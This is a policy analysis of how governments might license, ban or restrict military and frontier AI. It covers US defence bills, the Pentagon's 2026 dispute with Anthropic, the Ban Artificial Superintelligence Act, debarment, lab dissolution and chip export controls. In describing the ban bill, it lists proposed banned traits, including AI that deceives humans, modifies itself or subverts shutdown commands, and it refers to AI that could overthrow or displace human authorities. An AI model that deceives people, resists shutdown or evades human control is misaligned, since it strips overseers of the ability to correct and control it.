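The committee sent its bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), to the full Senate on 15 June, but its rules are not yet law. The House draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A House Armed Services Committee summary lists a programme for reporting AI incidents in the House draft, so that idea has support in both chambers. Congress had still not finished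 the legislation on 8 December, the date of a new House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass.

### Licensing general-purpose models

Licensing could also begin at the lab that trains a model, before anyone knows whether an army will use it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by the Republican U.S. senator Josh Hawley, would do this for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and could not release the model without doing so. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day.

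The bill forbids release without testing but sets no pass mark, so a lab that cooperated could release a model that did badly in every test. The department would have 360 days to propose a permanent system, which might include real licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress has not passed the bill.

The bill contains very little about military use. The department would consider a model's "weaponization potential". If a lab gave the Pentagon access to a new model, that would probably count as releasing it, but the department could not tell the Pentagon what to do with the model afterwards.

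The Trump administration has gained some control over model releases without a licensing law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework, expressly not a licence, that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

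If so, it lacks much of what makes the German system predictable. A German manufacturer can read the grounds for refusal before it applies and knows when it can claim compensation, whereas an American lab has only a voluntary framework and the example of what happened to Anthropic to go by. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

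On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A lab would not need its auditor's permission to sell its models, even if the auditor found that it guards them badly.

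The EU's AI Act exempts only exclusively military systems, so a lab that sells a general-purpose model to European businesses must follow the Act's rules for such models even if armies also buy it. Labs must also test the most capable models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine labs that break these rules, but it has no authority over a version that a defence ministry uses only for targeting.

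| Measure | Legal force | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Review of most autonomous weapons before development and fielding |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | Bill | The same review, plus records, testing and banned uses |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | None, though tests would cover weaponization |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary framework | None |
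| Commerce Department's order of 12 June | Binding on Anthropic until 1 July | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | None on exclusively military systems |

### When the customer grants the licence

A defence ministry that licenses weapons is deciding whether it can have them itself, and during a war it may want them within a month. Most licensing authorities do not want the product for themselves; a medicines regulator, for example, gains nothing if a particular pill reaches the market.

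Weapons laws usually exempt the state. The German defence ministry grants approvals within its own field, as BMWK notes, and the armed forces need no licence to make or acquire war weapons. Under Switzerland's *War Mat Act*, a manufacturer normally needs an initial licence, but not to carry out government orders for the Swiss armed forces. These exemptions make sense in a law meant to stop private companies from arming foreign wars or criminals, but they are a serious gap if the aim is to stop an army from using a weapon that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier.

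Governments have sometimes separated the job of promoting a technology from the job of licensing it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. After complaints that it was too lenient on safety, Congress split it up in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However, that commission does not license the navy's reactors.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority is a closer model. The Defence Ministry created it after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave had found that cost-cutting and reorganisation distracted the ministry from safety. The authority certifies military aircraft but neither buys nor flies them. It is still part of the ministry, so a minister who badly wanted an aircraft could pressure it to approve one. But its staff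 have access to secret designs and do not acquire the aircraft they approve.

The Pentagon's operational testing office could do something similar for autonomous weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. The Senate committee's draft would give it more work, but the Arms Control Association points out that the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The office needs thousands of trials to check one drone, so it could not do much with the remaining money.

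A government that both licenses general-purpose models and buys them could be too harsh on a lab as well as too lenient. Officials who see a model before release can look for dangers, but they also learn what it could do for the armed forces. If the lab refuses to sell on their terms, they could put pressure on it by delaying its releases, if they have the power to do so.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

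The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, but it shows how such pressure might work. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and a 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, these covered "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

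In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this term, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

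Anthropic went to court twice because the Pentagon had used two laws against it, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or tamper with a system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company that nobody accuses of working for an enemy.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
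|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Section 3252 | Designation blocked for the time being |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Section 4713 | Designation stays in force during the case |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Section 3252 | Designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Section 4713 | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

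The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The other designation was in force throughout.

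The judges in Washington considered a different question, whether the Pentagon had enough support for seeing a risk under section 4713. Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but does not revive Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

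The government argues that elected leaders and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might cut off service at any moment because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander who has built planning around a model cannot easily do without it in the middle of a war. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) points out that a supplier can also influence military decisions without giving an order, for instance by changing its terms, updating the model so that it refuses more requests, or withdrawing it.

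Anthropic replies that it was ready to work on everything except two uses, and that the government punished it for saying so publicly. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two prohibitions did not interfere with its plans at the time. The Pentagon could answer that it might need those uses later and did not want to have to negotiate with a company then.

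The worry about dependence is reasonable, but it does not justify everything the government did. Wei and Shu themselves recommend the much milder step of building military systems so that the army can swap one supplier's model for another and keep control of the rules, logs and final approval. A ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can also buy elsewhere. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works for the military, and the administration was looking for ways to adopt Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while the administration's lawyers defended the designation.

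Anthropic's prohibitions amounted to a private licence, which let the customer use the model on the supplier's conditions. But a lab can hardly check whether an army keeps to those conditions on a classified network. Anthropic could have enforced its conditions by training Claude to refuse certain tasks or by ending the service, which is what the government said it feared. An army can also avoid one lab's conditions by going to a competitor that has none.

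If Congress wrote such conditions into law, they would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon could not treat a company as a security risk for obeying them. The Senate committee's draft includes limits on surveillance that cover some of what Anthropic wanted, but it allows autonomous weapons as long as people exercise "appropriate" judgment. A lab that refused to supply any model for such weapons would be asking for more than the law required, and the Pentagon could still try to exclude it.

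## Bans on development and on particular companies

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts, the company could still train models and sell them to other customers. Some lawmakers want to stop the training itself. "Barring AI labs from development" may refer to any of four measures.

| Measure | Effect | What someone has to find | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a class of system | Nobody may create such a system | That a system fits the definition | A legislature writes the definition, and a regulator or court applies it |
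| Pause | Nobody may continue work above a certain level for the time being | That the work is above that level | Usually a regulator |
| Debarment | A named person or company may not take part in an activity | That this person or company broke the law or is unreliable | An agency official or a judge |
| Dissolution | The company ceases to exist | That it committed a serious violation | A court, or the authority that chartered it |

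Pauses and bans on a class of system apply to everyone, including firms that have done nothing wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to halt a whole field by treaty, because present training methods do not produce AI agents that people could trust with the power to overthrow them. A pause can also restrict something the field needs. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would stop the construction of AI data centres. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, its sponsors wanted to allow time for federal rules. An inspector could enforce the moratorium by looking for building sites, without judging whether any model was dangerous.

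Debarment and dissolution depend on what a particular company did. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by statute, so a court or agency has to determine what the company did. Congress can still stop federal agencies from buying from a named company. In 2017 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal computers, and an appeals court upheld the law because it protected the computers rather than punishing the company.

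### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban a class of AI system, impose a pause, dissolve companies, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce these measures.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's text defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a wider class that included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

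The ban also covers systems that fall well short of superintelligence. In the magazine Reason in November, Del Schlangen quotes a clause on "precursor" characteristics, those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also names the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

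No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. An investor could therefore break the law by funding such a system, and a university could break it by downloading one.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Senator Hawley's testing bill. It would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no end date, so a government that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

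Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, including for reckless violations. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the news site Common Dreams describes as losing the right to do business.

The bill does not target weapons. Suppose a drone maker trains a recognition model on 40,000 photographs, with 300 passes through the set and 5 × 10^11 calculations per photograph on each pass. The total is 6 × 10^18 calculations, less than a millionth of the threshold for the pause. The drone could then search an area and attack whatever it classed as a tank without having any of the traits listed above.

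The ban would affect military AI mainly through general-purpose models. A model that can hack into computers is attractive to a military cyber unit, and the bill would forbid a contractor to build it. The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for the armed forces, but the ban still might not bind them, because American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 2019, when it held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use a procedure for challenging patents. If courts read the bill the same way, a government laboratory might be allowed to build models that its contractors could not.

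### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors say the 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but they do not name a statute. Of the two relevant American laws, only one has a 20-year maximum.

| Law | Forbidden act | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Taking part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
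| 18 U.S.C. § 832 | Helping the nuclear programme of a terrorist group or of a state that sponsors terrorism | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

The proposed sentence is thus lighter than the main nuclear penalty, but people who knew less could be convicted under the bill. Prosecutors have rarely needed the nuclear laws. In one case, they charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos laboratory physicist, with conspiring to help develop an atomic weapon after he offered an undercover agent help with a bomb for Venezuela. He pleaded guilty to other counts, including passing on secret nuclear data, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2015.

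Unlike the builders of a nuclear bomb, an AI lab can create a forbidden ability by accident, because it often learns what a model can do only after training it. Suppose a lab's last model could break into badly protected servers, and the lab starts to train one ten times larger. Its managers may hope that the new model will lack this ability. If the law required intent, they would probably be innocent. Under a recklessness standard, they could be guilty of attempting or carrying out forbidden development, because they know of the risk. For a lab in this position, a ban on certain abilities comes close to a ban on training larger models.

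This may be what the sponsors want. Under an intent standard, a lab could always say that it had hoped for a harmless result. But the recklessness standard makes it more important that people can tell which systems the law forbids.

### Whether the bill would ban present models

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs are developing today, citing the sponsors' own press release from September. It said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration, but the bill also covers a system that automates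 the research.

The argument is convincing as a reading of the precursor clause. Even the main definition might soon cover a current model. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The possession rule could also catch safety researchers who train a small model to deceive people in order to study how to detect deception.

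The sponsors would probably accept part of this criticism. They want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, which implies that some systems already have them. They also point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta said they would pause or stop work if their models outgrew their safeguards. Casar told Roll Call that leaving such decisions to voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Some employees of AI companies agree. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

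Supporters defend the vague definition by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Resistbot's petition page *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays his argument that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries only experts can interpret, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late to act on.

This is a good argument for giving a regulator some discretion, but a weaker one for prison sentences, which require fair warning. Congress could answer much of the objection by letting the department publish tests for each trait, and by punishing only those who skipped the tests or ignored an order to stop. Developers would then know which current models the bill still covered.

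Other critics accept the worry about superintelligence but oppose a permanent ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new agency and thinks a pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the ban would give China an advantage without removing the risk. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements but would start the pause without waiting for them. How much this objection to acting alone matters depends on whether the United States could ever persuade China to stop while its own labs continued.

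The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses that term once without defining it.

British campaigners have tried to define superintelligence by the threat it poses to the authorities. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit its development and restrict its precursors. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a private member's bill along these lines, covering AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. The bill would create new crimes. However, private members' bills rarely become law, and an inspector would find it hard to test safely whether a model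 could displace a government.

### How weapons treaties define what they ban

The ban in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose, not on a list of germs. Article I forbids states to develop or keep agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax, but a plant that could fill hundreds of bombs with it would be hard to justify. The purpose test also covers germs discovered since 1972. However, inspectors or judges must infer purpose from equipment, quantities and records, and the Soviet programme exploited this by using civilian research as cover.

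The test does not transfer easily to military AI, because states have given up all hostile uses of germs but not of software. A law that allowed only AI with a peaceful purpose would ban the program that guides a missile to a tank. If the law allowed any lawful military purpose, an army could claim one for almost any targeting model. Legislators would have to name the purpose they object to, such as attacking people without a human choosing them.

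The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers lasers "specifically designed", as their only combat function or one of several, to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. A manufacturer cannot escape the ban by adding another use, but a laser made for measuring distances remains legal even if it happens to blind a soldier. The protocol sets the threshold for damage at eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes, which a doctor can measure.

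The protocol prohibits only the use and transfer of blinding lasers and does not mention development, although people often cite it as a ban made before the weapon came into wide use. States nevertheless gave up these weapons while they were few and of doubtful value. The United States cancelled one of its laser programmes in 1995, the same year that a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser at arms fairs.

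A design test could work for software made for one weapon. Investigators could examine the contract, the training images and the list of target types. If the list included "person" and another part of the program released the weapon without waiting for an operator, they would have good evidence that its makers designed it to attack people without an operator's approval. The test fails for a general-purpose model, which might be good at recognising soldiers even though its makers designed it to write emails, program computers and answer questions about photographs.

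The precursor clause in the Sanders bill avoids this problem by classifying systems by what they can do, whatever their makers intended. But a model that finds flaws in computer networks so that their owners can repair them can usually also be used to attack those networks. A test based on capability therefore covers dual-use software but cannot separate civilian products from military ones.

A legislature could ban the software that connects an autonomous weapon's target selection to its trigger. That would prohibit the small drone's third mode, in which it searches an area marked on a map, while still allowing companies to make general-purpose models, cameras and recognition models. But a company could sell the recognition and launch programs separately and leave a soldier to connect them.

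### National bills against autonomous weapons

Brazil's AI bill comes closest to a national ban on development. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 forbids the development, implementation and use of AI in autonomous weapon systems, with fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. However, another clause exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence. A drone that a company builds only for the Brazilian army seems to fall under this exemption, so the ban would mostly affect private users and perhaps makers of dual-use systems. The Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve the bill, was still working on it at the end of 2025.

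American bills have mostly dealt with how AI is used. CongressDocket's entry on S. 4113, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, describes much the same limits on the Pentagon's use of AI as the Senate committee's draft defence bill contains. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* also concerns the Pentagon's use of AI. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators proposed a ban on making and selling robots with mounted weapons, but exempted the military and its contractors.

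The EU has had a narrower rule in law since 2021, which bars its European Defence Fund from financing the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. The rule exempts defensive early-warning systems and countermeasures. Officials can enforce it when they read grant applications, without inspecting factories or proving anyone's state of mind. But member states can still fund the same weapons from their own budgets.

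### Debarment in practice

The US State Department debars people and companies convicted of violating the Arms Export Control Act from taking part in arms exports, usually for at least three years. They have to apply to be reinstated. The department can also debar someone without a criminal conviction, after an administrative procedure. Other firms need permission to involve a debarred person in an export, so debarment can put a small arms dealer out of business.

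Large suppliers have more bargaining power. In 2007 the American company ITT pleaded guilty to illegally exporting night-vision technology and agreed to pay $100 million. The State Department debarred the division involved but allowed exceptions. The settlement also let ITT spend half the money on developing better night-vision equipment for the American government, which needed the company's products.

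A federal agency can debar a company from government contracts if an agency official decides that it is not "presently responsible", meaning fit to do business with the government now. Grounds for debarment include a conviction for fraud, or a serious breach of contract that the agency shows is more likely than not to have occurred. The company can respond before a final decision. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years and applies across the executive branch, though existing contracts can continue and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. The supply-chain-risk designation that the Pentagon used against Anthropic is made under separate laws.

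In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing space units for 20 months because the company had obtained thousands of pages of documents from its competitor Lockheed Martin. Boeing lost about $1 billion worth of rocket launches, most of which went to Lockheed. The rest of Boeing kept selling aircraft to the armed forces. An official can impose a suspension much faster than a court can convict anyone, and the suspension takes away money the company expected to earn.

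Debarment works best as a limit on military AI when a company has acted against the wishes of its government customer, for example by hiding a drone's test results. It works badly when the government itself ordered the forbidden system. A company with enough private customers might also accept the loss of government work and carry on.

### A scientist excluded from a field

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines prohibited this, but no criminal law specifically covered it, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and convicted two colleagues. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

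Chinese authorities also banned him for life from providing assisted-reproduction services and from applying for state research money. The bans still allowed him to do science. After his release in 2022, he set up a privately funded gene therapy laboratory in Beijing, and he later spoke of returning to embryo research.

His original work required would-be parents, embryos and a clinic, so officials could make it much harder by telling clinics not to work with him. A debarred AI researcher needs computers and colleagues. Frontier work still requires thousands of advanced chips, and a regulator could tell the few companies that rent them out not to serve the researcher. But building a drone's recognition model takes only a few rented processors, and a friend could open the account in their own name.

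### When a court dissolves a lab

Suppose a court dissolves a frontier lab with 3,000 employees for recklessly building a banned model. The lab also supplies a lawful model to a defence ministry and owes $20 billion to the owners of its data centres.

If a court dissolved a company, its employees would soon have other offers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm gave up auditing public companies, and whole offices moved to its rivals. Dissolving a company is also hard to undo if the court made a mistake. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then hardly any of the firm was left.

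Even convicted managers can return to senior positions in the same industry. After the Second World War the Allies broke up IG Farben into companies that included Bayer and BASF. In 1948 American judges convicted Fritz ter Meer, an IG Farben director, of plunder and of using slave labour. By 1956 he was chairman of Bayer's supervisory board. To keep the people who approved a banned model out of the field, a court would have to debar them by name as well as banning the company.

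The model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, would be harder to keep track of than the staff. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in about 27 minutes. The court would have to secure every copy before announcing its decision, including any at cloud companies and on the ministry's classified network, which a liquidator might not have clearance to search.

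It would then have to decide what to do with the weights. The data-centre owners would want to sell them, since they may be the lab's most valuable property. The Sanders bill instead provides for the supervised destruction of superintelligent systems. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission is a modest precedent. It required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. But Everalbum had little reason to keep a secret copy, whereas a military model might be worth billions to another government.

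The ministry would still need a supplier for its legal model. American law does not let a contractor transfer a government contract without the government's consent, so the ministry could choose who took over the contract. It might pick a competitor that had just hired the team that used to serve the ministry. The data-centre owners would rent the chips to whoever could pay, perhaps to the same competitor.

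So within a year, the lab's people, processors and military customer could be together again under another name. Dissolving the lab would have cost the shareholders their money and delayed the work, but it would have stopped the banned model only if the ban also bound the competitor and someone had destroyed the weights. A researcher who took a job in Abu Dhabi would be largely beyond the reach of an American debarment order, though export controls might limit the technical knowledge they could share there.

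## Export controls on chips, drone parts and AI models

An export control is a rule that requires permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. An American engineer who emails a controlled chip design to a colleague in Abu Dhabi is exporting it, just as a company that ships chips there is. Many governments have export controls, but the American ones have the widest effect on military AI because American firms design most of the advanced chips and American law still applies to many goods after they leave the country.

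### An order from Dubai

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main American controls on dual-use goods. BIS's guide for exporters in *Part 732* starts with five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

Suppose a distributor in Texas gets an order from a trader in Dubai for 200 small computers of a kind used to steer warehouse robots. The distributor first looks for the computer on the Commerce Control List, which describes each controlled product and the reasons for controlling it. A chart of countries then shows whether those reasons mean that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence. A product that is not on the list can usually be exported to most countries without a licence.

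Even if the computer is not on the list, rules on end use and end users may stop the sale. BIS requires a licence for any item under its regulations if the seller has "knowledge" that it is meant for military use in Russia or for a Russian military user. In early 2022, a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, extended this rule to nearly everything except food and medicine.

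A seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. Under a footnote in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, knowledge includes "reason to know", and the full definition covers awareness that something is highly probable. If the Dubai trader wants the computers sent to a freight company in St Petersburg and won't say what they are for, the distributor has to find out more or refuse the order. Ignorance therefore protects suppliers less than it does under the law of war crimes.

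American law also covers re-exports, so if the trader sends the computers on to Russia, that shipment may need a licence just as one from Texas would. The rules can also cover a foreign product that contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, or one that a foreign factory makes with American technology. This is how the United States can restrict chips from a factory in Taiwan.

### Prison without proof of a war crime

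The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilfully breaking these rules. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same maximum sentence. The offence extends to people who help, and the statute also forbids financing, storing or forwarding goods while knowing that somebody is about to break the rules. Lying to the authorities and failing to correct an earlier statement after the facts change are also violations.

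The Commerce Department can also impose penalties without a criminal trial. For each violation it can fine a company $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can revoke the company's licences and ban it from exporting controlled goods. A convicted person forfeits the goods and the proceeds, and can lose the right to export for up to ten years.

A person can be convicted of an export offence even if no war crime took place. To convict the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes, prosecutors had to prove that he knew Iraq would make poison gas from his chemical. In an export case, an American prosecutor has to prove that the accused sent goods without a required licence, or helped to, and knew that this was unlawful. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone died or that the drone containing the part ever flew. In July 2024 a court in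 Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months in prison for sending Russia electronics of a kind used in its Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones.

A 2024 EU directive on sanctions requires member states to make some exports of military and dual-use goods a crime even if the exporter was only seriously negligent. The managers of a components firm could therefore face prison for negligence of a kind that war-crimes law normally does not punish.

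Under export controls, the offence is exporting without permission, so a company that has a valid licence and keeps to it commits no offence, even if its customer uses the goods to attack civilians. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to approve a transfer of weapons or their parts if they know the buyer will use them for war crimes. But the United States never ratified the treaty, Russia never signed it, and it does not cover general-purpose chips.

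### The chip rules of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion calculations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100, which people often use as a unit of computing power, has a TPP of about 15,800.

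US chip export rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for advanced chips that covered most of the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which has more memory than the H100, to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026).

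The present rules took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented them as a way to stop companies from avoiding shipment limits by using chips remotely in third countries. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters again need a licence to send advanced chips to several groups of countries that include China and Russia. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Buyers in these five countries are exempt if they have an American parent company.

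The part on remote access applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. A data centre that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's legal claims about existing data centres are contestable.

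Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, they would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 calculations, the total at which the Sanders bill would pause training. So the rule allows a fair amount of research but not the training of the largest models. A Chinese company could also try renting 500 chips from each of several data centres, since the rule counts sites together only if they are networked to work as one. The company would struggle to train a single large model that way, but it could easily run many copies of a finished one.

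### Smuggled chips and dummy servers

Large numbers of chips have reached China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone document nearly 300,000.

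Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs offices sometimes record the same shipment differently, so the gap alone does not prove smuggling. Dealers have also offered controlled chips openly. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that sellers' figures were unreliable.

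American prosecutors have begun to bring larger cases. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, over servers containing Nvidia chips. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Shao worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a data-centre company. Shao allegedly used several companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The indictment extends an existing case against people who worked for the server maker Super Micro, one of whom is awaiting trial.

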